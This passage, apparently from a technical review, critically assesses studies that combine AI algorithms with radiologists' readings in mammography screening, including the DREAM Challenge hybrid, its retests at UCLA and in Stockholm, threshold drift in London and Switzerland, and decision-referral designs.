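| Best single algorithm | 0.858 | 66.3% | 3,350 |
| CEM (algorithms only) | 0.895 | 76.1% | 2,370 |
| Radiologist | – | 90.5% | 940 |
| CEM+R (algorithms and radiologist) | 0.942 | 92.0% | 790 |

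Merging the algorithms produced almost 1,000 fewer false alarms per 10,000 examinations than the best single algorithm, but still two and a half times as many as the radiologists. Combining the merged algorithms with the radiologist's decision produced about 150 fewer false alarms per 10,000 examinations than the radiologists alone, a reduction of roughly one in six.

Most of the hybrid's accuracy came from the radiologist. The algorithms added a little, which fits the previous section's rough estimate for an algorithm whose errors partly overlap with a radiologist's. Schaffter and colleagues note that their finding also agrees with the result for an earlier hybrid from New York University, which averaged a neural network's estimate with a radiologist's.

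Specificity is the better comparison here, because the AUCs don't show whether the algorithms improve the radiologists' readings. The rise in AUC from 0.895 to 0.942 shows only that a radiologist improves the algorithms, as expected. The radiologists made only yes-or-no decisions, so they have no measured AUC to compare with the hybrid's. If their ROC curve had the standard shape derived from bell curves, their sensitivity and specificity would imply an AUC of about 0.95, slightly higher than the hybrid's. The hybrid does well near the point where the radiologists work and less well elsewhere, because it can rank the women whom the radiologist did not recall only by the algorithms' scores.

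### Would it spare half a million women?

Schaffter and colleagues estimated that combining machine-learning predictions with radiologists' readings could cut the American recall rate from 9.5% to 8%. With about 40 million women screened each year, more than half a million would avoid unnecessary tests.

The arithmetic is correct, but the labels are slightly off. The rates of 9.5% and 8% are the shares of cancer-free women recalled (100% minus the specificity). The recall rates for all women screened at Kaiser, including those with cancer, would be about 10% and 8.5%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points either way, and 1.5% of 40 million is 600,000.

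The figure of 40 million is a little doubtful. The US Food and Drug Administration's *MQSA National Statistics*, compiled from the facilities it certifies, put the total at about 43 million mammography procedures a year in March 2025. That total counts procedures rather than women and includes mammograms taken to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding, so the number of women screened must be lower, perhaps much lower. But the estimate would fall under half a million only if that number were below about 33 million, so this assumption matters less than the others.

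One of those assumptions is that American radiologists still raise as many false alarms as the Kaiser radiologists did. Most of them now use tomosynthesis. The FDA counted 8,266 certified facilities with tomosynthesis equipment out of 8,963, and Onega and colleagues found that the recall rate was two percentage points lower with tomosynthesis than with standard digital mammography. That is a larger drop than the 1.5 points the hybrid achieved. The DREAM algorithms were trained on standard mammograms, and nothing in the study suggests that they would lower the recall rate with tomosynthesis by another 1.5 points.

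The estimate also extends a result from one health system to the whole country. When Hsu and colleagues tried CEM+R on women screened at the University of California, Los Angeles, it did no better than the radiologists. Christoph Lee, one of the study's authors, said in Axis Imaging News that the combination "could potentially" prevent 500,000 work-ups but first needed robust clinical validation. The number is best read as how many work-ups could be prevented if the result held nationwide.

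### The Swedish results

Because Sweden uses double reading, Schaffter and colleagues could test the hybrid there in two ways. They first gave the formula only the first reader's decision, as a stand-in for American single reading, and then the two readers' final decision. They kept the American weights both times. The table applies the results to 10,000 examinations, about 47 of which were of women with cancer.

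| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 77.1% | 88.0% | 36 | 1,190 |
| CEM | 77.1% | 92.5% | 36 | 750 |
| First reader | 77.1% | 96.7% | 36 | 330 |
| CEM+R with first reader's decision | 77.1% | 98.5% | 36 | 150 |
| Double reading | 83.9% | 98.5% | 39 | 150 |
| CEM+R with double reading's decision | 83.9% | 98.1% | 39 | 190 |

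The hybrid's improvement over the first reader was even larger in Sweden than in the United States. It found as many cancers with less than half the false alarms. Nobody had adjusted the formula to Swedish women or to Swedish radiologists, who recall far fewer women than American radiologists do. This result is therefore the study's best evidence that an algorithm and a single radiologist can do better together.

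But adding a second radiologist helped more than adding the algorithms. Double reading matched the hybrid's specificity of 98.5% and raised sensitivity from 77.1% to 83.9%, which amounts to about 3 more cancers detected per 10,000 examinations, or some 53 in the whole Swedish data set. A programme that replaced double reading with this hybrid, at this threshold, would save radiologists a great deal of time but miss those cancers. The threshold could be lowered, and a fair test of replacing the second reader would compare the one-reader hybrid with double reading at 83.9% sensitivity.

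Adding the algorithms to double reading did not help. Specificity fell by 0.4 percentage points, which raised false alarms by about a quarter, so Schaffter and colleagues understate the result when they write that the hybrid "did not significantly improve" on the readers' joint decision. Chance in the sample of healthy women is unlikely to explain the drop. The data included more than 67,000 cancer-free women, so the ordinary margin of error around each specificity is about a tenth of a point. Double reading also did better than the hybrid in nearly every subgroup of women.

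### Why didn't the algorithms help two radiologists?

Schaffter and colleagues attribute this result to the formula's weights, which were trained on recall decisions by American radiologists reading alone. A joint decision by two Swedish radiologists should get more weight. The researchers add that a formula trained on joint decisions would probably do better than double reading.

The first part of this explanation must be at least partly right. A combination with ideal weights never performs worse than any of its inputs, so a hybrid that fell short of double reading's 98.5% had the wrong weights for these women.

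Among the Kaiser women, the odds of cancer were about 58 times higher after a recall than after no recall. The ratio was about 99 for the Swedish first reader and about 340 for double reading. If the algorithms' errors were independent of the radiologists', these ratios would be the right weights for R (b₉ would be the ratio's logarithm). By this rough calculation, a formula trained at Kaiser would undervalue a joint Swedish decision by a factor of almost six. It would cancel recalls that the two readers had good reason to make and instead recall women with high AI scores whom both readers had passed.

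The same formula also undervalued the first Swedish reader, but by less than a factor of two, and there the algorithms added enough to make up for it.

It is much less clear that retraining would produce a worthwhile gain. By the bell-curve formula from the previous section, the strength of CEM in Sweden was about 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the first reader and 3.2 for double reading. If the scores of CEM and double reading had a correlation of 0.5, the figure estimated earlier for mammography, the best possible combination of the two would have a specificity of about 98.6%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. With a correlation of about 0.3, which would roughly reproduce the hybrid's actual gain over the first reader, specificity would rise to 99.1%, or about 60 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women. Both estimates are probably generous, since the formula assumes graded scores from the radiologists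 as well as the algorithms. The authors' optimism is reasonable, but the gain could be anything from negligible to modest.

Verification bias also made the second comparison harder for the algorithms, because the readers' joint decision determined which Swedish women had further tests. If only the second reader caught a tumour, a high AI score for that woman counted as correct. If both readers missed it, a high score counted as correct only if she was diagnosed within 12 months. Swedish women in the study typically waited 18 months to two years between screenings, so some tumours must have been found too late to count.

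The first reader missed about 179 of the 780 Swedish cancers, and double reading missed about 126. The algorithms therefore had fewer missed cancers to find when combined with double reading, and those were also the hardest cases, since two radiologists had cleared them.

### How far to trust the gain over one reader

The study's main positive finding is the gain over a single radiologist, but several features of its design make that gain less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

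The most important limitation is that Schaffter and colleagues, like the Danish teams, chose the threshold using the test data, so a clinic could not count on the same balance of recalls and missed cancers. This is common. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 studies in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, and only one used a threshold fixed beforehand.

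Setting the threshold this way also adds uncertainty that the study's margins of error leave out. The American test set had 283 women with cancer, and the radiologists missed about 40 of them. The hybrid's threshold was therefore set at the score that about 40 cancers fell below, and a few unusual cases could have moved it substantially. The published margin for the hybrid's specificity, 0.3 points either way, was calculated as if the threshold were known exactly. Hsu and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling their women many times, which captures more of this uncertainty. They got a margin of 0.9 points for the same model, even with about twice as many cancers as the American test set had. By that standard, the American gain of 1.5 points is far from secure. The Swedish gain of 1.8 points is more secure because it is based on 780 cancers.

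The study also used one-tailed statistical tests, which test only whether the hybrid is better, not whether it is worse, so an improvement can reach statistical significance on weaker evidence. This makes little difference to the main results, whose P values were below 0.001, but would matter more for any result near the significance threshold.

The choice of algorithms gave the ensemble a small advantage in the United States. The organisers ranked the teams on the American (Kaiser) test set, invited the best eight to continue, and later scored the ensemble on the same set. Some of the eight may have ranked highly partly because their algorithms happened to suit the women in that set. Freeman and colleagues say the choice was based on the Swedish data, but Schaffter and colleagues describe a ranking on the Kaiser set. If Schaffter and colleagues are right, the Swedish result is unaffected,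 and since the gain there was larger, favourable selection cannot explain the whole finding.

The hybrid was no better than the radiologist for women aged 70 and over in either country. In the American data, it was also no better for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only 81 women in the American test set had it, too few to rule out a modest gain.

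The hybrid also only matched the radiologist for some American women who had had an earlier mammogram. The paper describes that mammogram as "9 months or earlier" in one place and "9 months or more earlier" in another. The second wording would cover nearly every woman who attends regularly and has an earlier mammogram on file. If it is correct, much of the American gain came from women for whom the radiologist had no earlier images for comparison, and a clinic with good records should expect a smaller gain.

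The age of the algorithms points the other way, since all of them date from 2017 and later ones are better. Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*, report on a similar competition that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran in 2023. According to RSNA, an ensemble of the competition's ten best algorithms performed almost as well as an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia, which CEM did not. In a hybrid, stronger algorithms would add more to a radiologist's decision, unless their errors had also become more like the radiologist's.

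No radiologist saw an AI score, so the study could not measure how people would react to the software. In a clinic, somebody would have to act on a low score by sending home women whom a radiologist wanted to recall. Radiologists who knew that software would check their recalls might also recall women more freely or read less carefully. Freeman and colleagues, in a review for the UK National Screening Committee, took more than half of their 131,822 women from the DREAM study's Swedish data. They included its results for the algorithms alone but excluded simulated combinations with radiologists' decisions, arguing that such simulations do not reliably predict what radiologists will do when they work with AI.

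## Did the gain hold up in other studies and other populations?

The evidence is mixed. Teams in New York and Stockholm also found that combining a radiologist's reading with an algorithm's prediction could help. But when researchers tested the DREAM Challenge's formula on women screened in Los Angeles, the gain over a single radiologist disappeared. Such retests are rare. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review of 30 studies that tested algorithms on outside data, includes 18 that tested the algorithm as an independent reader and 8 that compared radiologists with and without its help. Neither design combines readings and predictions in a formula.

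### New York: averaging two probabilities

Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, trained a neural network on mammograms from New York University's health system. They then gave 720 examinations to each of 14 readers: 12 radiologists with 2 to 25 years of experience, a radiologist in training and a medical student. The readers did not decide whether to recall anyone. They gave each breast a probability of cancer between 0% and 100%, and the hybrid was a weighted average:

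hybrid = λ × (reader's probability) + (1 − λ) × (network's probability)

With λ = 0.5, the reader and the network have equal weight. The reader and hybrid figures are averages over the 14 readers.

| | AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.778 | 0.364 |
| Network | 0.876 | 0.318 |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.431 |

The precision-recall AUC is the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall"). "Recall" here does not mean calling women back. Random scores would give a value close to the share of breasts with cancer, which was 62 out of 1,440, or 0.043.

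The network had a higher ordinary AUC than the readers but a lower precision-recall AUC. The ordinary AUC measures how well cancers are ranked above all the cancer-free breasts, including the many that no reader would worry about, while the precision-recall AUC depends mostly on the top of the ranking. So the network ranked the whole set better, but the breasts that the readers found most suspicious were more often cancerous than those the network scored highest. The hybrid beat both on both measures. Its ordinary AUC was only 0.015 above the network's, but its precision-recall AUC was 0.067 above the readers'. The second gain is more persuasive because a screening programme recalls only women near the top of the ranking.

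Averaging also made the readers' AUCs more alike. On their own, the readers had AUCs from 0.705 to 0.860, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The standard deviation of the 14 hybrids' AUCs was 0.011, since the same network supplied half of every score.

The best λ varied a lot between readers. The network's best weight was lower for stronger readers, as the bell-curve formula would predict. Readers' habits probably matter too. One reader may write 60% for anything odd while another reserves 60% for near-certain cancers, and in a plain average the reader who uses bigger numbers has more influence. A λ fitted to each reader would correct for both skill and habit, but Wu and colleagues had no separate data for fitting it. Choosing the best λ on the test examinations would have overstated the hybrid's performance, so they used 0.5 for everybody. In this respect their result is more reliable than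 the DREAM study's, which relied on thresholds chosen on the test data.

However, half of the examinations in the test set came from women who had gone on to have a biopsy, compared with 2.5% in the university's full data, and cancer was about 20 times as common. This "enrichment" was necessary because 14 people cannot each read 100,000 mammograms to see a few hundred cancers, but it changes the results. Removing easy healthy cases lowers the AUC because the healthy cases that remain look more like cancer. The network's AUC was 0.895 on ordinary screening examinations and 0.850 on biopsied women alone. Precision changes even more, since it depends on how common cancer is. The three rows in the table may keep the same order in a clinic, but their values won't be the same.

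Readers also behave differently in a test. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a "laboratory effect", in which readers of cancer-rich test sets recall more cases than they would at work. In the New York study, readers saw only the images given to the network, and Wu and colleagues concede that this is not quite the task radiologists perform. Readers working below their usual standard have more to gain from being combined with a model, so the improvement may be larger than a clinic would see. The New York study also matched mammograms only with biopsies from the following 120 days, so it left out most interval cancers.

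The network also had the advantage of being tested on mammograms from the same health system as its training data. In *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested it in South Australia. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.84, and retraining it on local mammograms raised the AUC only to 0.86. Those figures are for the network alone, but a hybrid depends on the network's predictions.

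### Stockholm: one good algorithm out of three

Mattie Salim and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute, which had provided the DREAM Challenge's Swedish mammograms, compared three commercial algorithms. The algorithms' suppliers asked to remain anonymous and had no influence on the study, according to Karolinska Institutet (2020). The researchers studied 8,805 women, 739 of them with cancer, and reweighted the sample to resemble ordinary screening. They set each algorithm's threshold so that its specificity was as close as possible to the first readers'. Ridley reports the results in *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*.

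| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Second reader | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Double reading with consensus | 85.0% | 98.5% |
| Algorithm 1 | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| Algorithm 2 | 67.0% | 96.6% |
| Algorithm 3 | 67.4% | 96.7% |
| First reader combined with algorithm 1 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

In Salim and colleagues' study, the first reader and the best algorithm together found more cancers than two radiologists did, but they also raised more false alarms. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the pair would find about two more cancers than double reading and raise about 550 more false alarms.

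The overlap between the algorithm's errors and the first reader's fits the pattern in the Danish and Californian data. The algorithm caught about half of the cancers that the first reader missed, and their false alarms hardly overlapped. Each wrongly flagged 3.4% of healthy women, and together they wrongly flagged 7.0%, roughly the sum of their separate rates.

If the first reader's ROC curve followed the standard bell-curve model, the pair did slightly better than that reader would have done alone by recalling more women. Lowering the reader's threshold until sensitivity reached 88.6% would leave a specificity of about 91.5%, compared with the pair's 93.0%. The same calculation for double reading gives 97.7%, far better than the pair. This matches the DREAM result, in which the algorithm improved on one radiologist but not on two. The comparison with double reading is somewhat unfair, however,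 because the two radiologists' figure comes after a consensus discussion had removed many false alarms, while nobody had discussed the algorithm's flags.

The choice of product mattered more than the choice of rule. Algorithms 2 and 3 had sensitivity about 15 percentage points lower than algorithm 1 and did worse than the first reader. The algorithms were anonymized, so a hospital could not find out which one it was about to buy. The sample also excluded women with implants or a previous breast cancer.

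### Los Angeles: the same formula on different women

Hsu and colleagues carried out the most direct retest, running CEM and CEM+R on 37,317 screening examinations of 26,817 women at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Several members of the DREAM team took part, so the results can't be blamed on a rival team's careless handling of the software. The women were more diverse than the mostly White populations in Washington State and Stockholm. Of the examinations, 59% were of White women, 11% of Hispanic women, 10% of Asian women and 9% of Black women. A single radiologist had read each examination in routine practice. The sample contained extra cancers and false alarms, so Hsu and colleagues weighted the results to match the full set of about 121,000 examinations.

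The table puts the three populations side by side. In each, the hybrid's specificity is the one it reached at the radiologist's sensitivity.

| | Kaiser | Karolinska, first reader | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Radiologist's specificity | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| CEM+R's specificity | 92.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| AUC of CEM | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| AUC of CEM+R | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

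At UCLA the hybrid raised about 50 more false alarms per 10,000 women than the radiologists did, whereas at Kaiser it had raised 150 fewer. At a second threshold, where the hybrid matched the radiologists' specificity of 93.0%, its sensitivity was lower, at 81.3%. Either difference could easily be due to chance (P values of 0.18 and 0.20). But Hsu and colleagues chose both thresholds on the UCLA data itself, which should have favoured the hybrid, and it still showed no gain. Both CEM and CEM+R overestimated the risk of cancer at UCLA, so a threshold set as a fixed probability at Kaiser would probably have flagged too many women.

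The algorithms performed poorly without the radiologist. At the radiologists' specificity, CEM detected 54.7% of cancers, and the 11 individual models detected between 40% and 53%.

The hybrid performed worst in women who had already had breast cancer. It detected 59.6% of cancers in this group, compared with 85.0% for the radiologists, and its specificity was 80.3%, compared with their 94.5%. Surgery to remove a tumour leaves a scar that can look like a new cancer. A radiologist who knows about the operation can discount the scar, but most teams had trained their models on public datasets that usually exclude such women.

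These women accounted for only about 6% of examinations, but the 14-point gap among them lowered the hybrid's overall specificity by almost 0.9 points. By rough arithmetic, the hybrid's specificity for everyone else was about 0.4 points higher than the radiologists'. The poor results for women with scars turned a small gain into a small loss, but they explain only part of the difference from Kaiser.

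The hybrid's specificity was also lower than the radiologists' for Hispanic women, at 89.4% against 92.6%, or 32 more needless recalls per 1,000 women without cancer. For most other groups the two performed about the same. Both caught about 68% of cancers in dense breasts and about 85% in other breasts, so the algorithms did not help with dense breasts, where radiologists most need it. Hsu and colleagues call the subgroup analysis exploratory, and when a study compares many groups a few differences will appear by chance. The gap for women with a previous cancer is too large to be due to chance. The gap for Hispanic women is less certain, and the study cannot show whether it comes from the make-up of the training data or from something else about these women's examinations.

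### Why did the gain vanish when the AUC didn't?

The hybrid's AUC of 0.93 at UCLA comes mostly from the radiologist's decisions, as at Kaiser, so it does not by itself show that the gain held up. A bare recall decision, treated as a score of 0 or 1, has an AUC equal to the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which at UCLA is 0.878. The algorithms raised this to 0.93 by ranking women within two groups, those the radiologist had recalled and those the radiologist had not. But about 93% of women were in the second group, and most of them would stay below any threshold that a clinic would use. Ranking them well raises the AUC without changing who gets recalled. Whether the hybrid outperforms the radiologist depends on how well it ranks women close to its two thresholds.

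The bell-curve formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain was lost at UCLA because the algorithms were less accurate there. At Kaiser, the radiologists' strength was about 2.39 and CEM's about 1.77. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combination would have a specificity of 92.0% at the radiologists' sensitivity, which is what CEM+R achieved. At UCLA, the radiologists' strength was 2.41 but CEM's was only 1.48, and the best combination would reach 93.3%, compared with the radiologists' 93.0%. On this estimate, the drop in the algorithms' accuracy alone would remove about four fifths of the gain, whatever weights were used, and unsuitable weights could account for the rest. The estimate depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody measured. At 0.3, which fits the Swedish results better, ideal weights would still have produced a gain of about 1.5 points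 at UCLA.

Radiologists performed almost equally well at Kaiser and UCLA, so the cancers at UCLA were probably not much harder to see. Something about the mammograms or the women there lowered the algorithms' performance in particular.

Hsu and colleagues suspect underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss as a general problem in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many models can usually fit the same training data equally well while relying on different features of the images, and testing them on more data from the same source cannot distinguish them.

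Two networks can have the same AUC at Kaiser even if one relies on ragged tumour edges and growth between mammograms, while the other flags any distorted tissue. If few women in the training and test data have surgical scars, the second rule works about as well as the first, and the results don't distinguish the two networks. At a hospital that screens many women with scars, the second network would raise many false alarms, so external validation there can expose the difference.

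An ensemble gives partial protection, because averaging reduces the effect of errors that differ between models. Consistent with this, CEM had a higher AUC at UCLA than any of its 11 member models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.83. But averaging can't fix a gap that all the models share, such as a lack of women with scars in the training data.

It is still unclear whether underspecification is the right explanation. The models may instead have been trained on too few women from some groups to make reliable predictions for them, which is a more ordinary problem. One way to check would be to train the same network several times from different random starting values and see whether copies that perform equally well on the original population perform differently on others. Hsu and colleagues treated the 11 models as black boxes and did not try this. Either way, screening programs should test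 the software on local women before using it.

### Have newer algorithms changed the picture?

All of these algorithms date from 2020 or earlier. RSNA's 2023 competition drew 1,687 newer ones, and Chen and colleagues assessed 1,537 of them on mammograms of 5,415 women from one American and one Australian site. They combined algorithms only with each other, not with a radiologist, and the ensemble recalled a case if at least one member did (the "any flags" rule).

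| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Median algorithm | 27.6% | 98.7% |
| Best algorithm | 48.6% | 99.5% |
| Best 3 together | 60.7% | 98.8% |
| Best 10 together | 67.8% | 97.8% |

Chen told RSNA (2025) that the team was "surprised that different AI algorithms were so complementary". The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because any such rule finds more cancers. Assuming a standard bell-shaped curve, lowering the best algorithm's threshold would give the same two sensitivities with specificities of about 98.8% and 98.1%, and the ensembles did no better. That calculation is unreliable at such extreme thresholds, but testing whether the algorithms are complementary requires a comparison at equal sensitivity.

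RSNA's comparison with an average European or Australian radiologist also needs care, because the test set included only cancers found at screening, which inflates the algorithms' sensitivity. The algorithms also missed some cancers that a person would be expected to see. In one example from RSNA, none of the ten best algorithms recalled a 6 mm spiked mass that someone at the screening clinic had caught, which is a small argument for keeping a radiologist in the combination. Results again varied by location, with the top three algorithms together catching 68.1% of the cancers at the Australian site but only 52.0% at the American one.

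Google's system is much stronger. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 women screened by five English services, mostly in 2016. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next three-yearly screen, so all the sensitivities look low. The software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first readers 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. Some of the software's extra detections must have been luck, since it marked the correct location in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53% of the flagged cancers found at the next screen.

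The software did best with women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for a radiologist to consult. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first readers, and found at least as many cancers. Among returning women, it found more cancers than the readers but also recalled more women. Combining the software with a radiologist may therefore help less at a woman's first screen, where the software alone already does better than the readers.

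Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second of the two human readers with the software. Before arbitration, the human and the software together caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had caught. Google examined in a companion study how many of the additional detections would remain after arbitration.

Unlike Hsu and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any ethnic or social group, possibly because Google had trained its system on a deliberately broad collection of mammograms. But the study did not include women under special surveillance or women with implants. They estimate that reliably checking one subgroup takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The UCLA data included only 1,864 examinations of women known to have had breast cancer.

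An algorithm that is more accurate on its own does not necessarily add more to radiologists' readings. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an old and a new version of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The new version gave its top score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the radiologists' false alarms, up from 25.2%.

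The update made the software agree more often with radiologists, whether they were right or wrong, but did not improve its detection of cancers they had overlooked. In the bell-curve formula, the algorithm's strength increased, and its correlation with the radiologists probably did too. The update would therefore help a screening programme that wanted the software to replace a reader, but not one that wanted it to catch cancers readers miss.

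### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

After the retrospective study, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in, and the readers never saw the results. The team had set its thresholds using older data, most of it from around 2016.

Within about two weeks, the thresholds were clearly too low. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the software's recall rate within two percentage points of the first readers'. First readers at both services were then recalling 4.7% of women. The software's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the target, and to 10% at the second, which did not.

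The software still ranked women as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the old and the new data. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more women score above a fixed threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold wrongly flags 5.7% of healthy women, raising every score by only 0.4 standard deviations roughly doubles the false alarms.

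New X-ray equipment was probably one cause. In the retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on the older model. The human readers had also become more cautious about recalling women since 2016, which widened the gap. Even a software upgrade to an X-ray machine can change the images enough to shift an algorithm's scores.

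Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that a single new threshold sometimes isn't enough. They ran the ProFound AI software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from machines by three manufacturers. On a scale that runs up to 100, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 16 for the Philips machine, 30 for the GE machine and 37 for the Siemens machine. With a threshold of 23 for all three, the software flagged 18.6% of women. Separate thresholds cut this to 12.7% and allowed the software to detect two more of the cancers found at screening.

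On the Philips machine, however, the software still caught only 77% of cancers, while radiologists reading the same images caught 94%. Cancers on that machine had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on the other two. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips figures are imprecise because they include only 35 cancers, but the pattern resembles UCLA's more than London's, in that the software had become worse at ranking mammograms with cancer above those without, which moving the threshold cannot fix.

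Both problems also affect a hybrid. In CEM+R, if A, the weighted sum of the algorithms' scores, rises by the same amount for every woman, this effectively lowers both of the hybrid's thresholds, so it overturns fewer of the radiologist's recalls and adds more of its own. Resetting the overall threshold corrects this without changing the weights. If the ranking has got worse, the weights are wrong too, and refitting them requires knowing each local woman's eventual diagnosis.

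The diagnoses are slow to arrive. Kelly and colleagues could react in two weeks only because they monitored the recall rate, which is known immediately but doesn't show missed cancers. Their whole silent run included only 73 women with cancer found at screening, so they could have missed a serious fall in sensitivity even if they had known every outcome.

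## Should both read every mammogram, or should the work be divided?

A hybrid such as CEM+R saves no time, because a radiologist has to read every mammogram before the formula can run. The alternative is to use the software alone for cases where its predictions are confident and have radiologists read the rest. This can save time without losing accuracy if the hybrid it replaces uses only a yes-or-no decision from the radiologist.

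Since CEM+R amounts to two thresholds on the algorithms' combined score, the radiologist's decision affects the result only for women who score between them. A programme could therefore run the algorithms first, send only these women's mammograms to a radiologist, and reach the same decision about every woman.

This equivalence fails if radiologists give graded opinions, as they did in the New York study, because a radiologist who is 95% sure of cancer could then outweigh a low score. It also depends on radiologists reading the middle group as they do now, even with the easy cases removed.

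### Decision referral

Leibig and colleagues tested such a division on German data. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call it decision referral. It works as follows:

1. The software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software classes the mammogram as normal.
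3. If the score is above an upper threshold, the software flags the woman. This is the "safety net" for cancers that a radiologist might miss.
4. If the score falls between the two, the radiologist decides, without seeing the score.

The team chose both thresholds on a separate set of examinations. In the main setting, 3% of cancers in that set scored below the lower threshold and 2% of healthy women scored above the upper one. The team then applied the thresholds unchanged to 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, and weighted the results to match an ordinary screening population.

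| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more cleared and fewer flagged | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, fewer cleared and more flagged | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than the radiologist on both measures, yet dividing the work between them beat the radiologist on both. This is possible because the software has to beat the radiologist only on the cases it decides. Here is an example with invented numbers that roughly reproduce the result. Suppose that, out of 100 cancers, the software makes confident predictions on 60 and gets 57 of them right, while the radiologist would have caught 54 of those 60. Of the other 40, the radiologist catches 33 and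 the software would have caught 28. The radiologist alone finds 87 cancers and the software alone finds 85, but together they find 90 when the cases are divided this way.

The software's AUC was 0.951 on all the examinations and 0.982 on those it scored with high confidence. Part of that increase comes from dropping the examinations with middling scores, which are the hardest to rank. It is more telling that the software also beat the radiologists on the same high-confidence examinations.

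The fourth row of the table comes closest to the fair test, which holds sensitivity equal. Sensitivity was 0.4 percentage points lower than the radiologist's, a difference that could easily be chance. Specificity was 2.5 points higher, or about 250 fewer false flags per 10,000 women, and the software cleared nearly three quarters of examinations. Not all of those flags would have led to recalls, because in Germany a consensus meeting reviews them first and dismisses many.

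Vara, the Berlin company behind the software, funded the study. The simulation made the favourable assumption that radiologists accept every confident decision the software makes. In the design that Leibig and colleagues propose for clinics, the software would fill in a normal report for the radiologist, or warn them if they judged a suspicious mammogram normal, and the radiologist could overrule either. Radiologists would do better than in the simulation if they overruled the software only when it was wrong, but they might also dismiss correct warnings.

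The study also counted only cancers that screening had found, so the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of what two readers caught together. It left out any cancers that the software might have detected but both readers had missed. More importantly, the simulation covers only one of the two readers, so the second could still find a cancer that the software cleared for the first. Leibig and colleagues note that if both readers used decision referral, it would eliminate more than half of all readings. But both would then rely on the same software, and if it cleared a cancer for one reader, it would clear it for the other as well.

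### Deferring when the software is unsure

A neural network can give a very high or very low score and still be wrong. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center therefore built software that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their test on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. They used half of the examinations to choose thresholds and the other half to check them.

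The software marks suspicious regions, gives each a probability of cancer, and combines these into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the team tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some came from running the network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off, to see how much the answer moved. The best measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. If p is that probability:

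entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. A region with a 2% probability has an entropy of 0.14, and one with 20% has 0.72. If the entropy was above a limit, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. If it was below the limit, the examination's score alone determined whether the woman was recalled.

Since entropy depends only on the probability p, a limit on entropy is equivalent to a band of probabilities centred on 50%. The method is therefore closer to decision referral than its name suggests. It differs mainly in applying the band to one region's probability and using a separate score to decide the confident cases.

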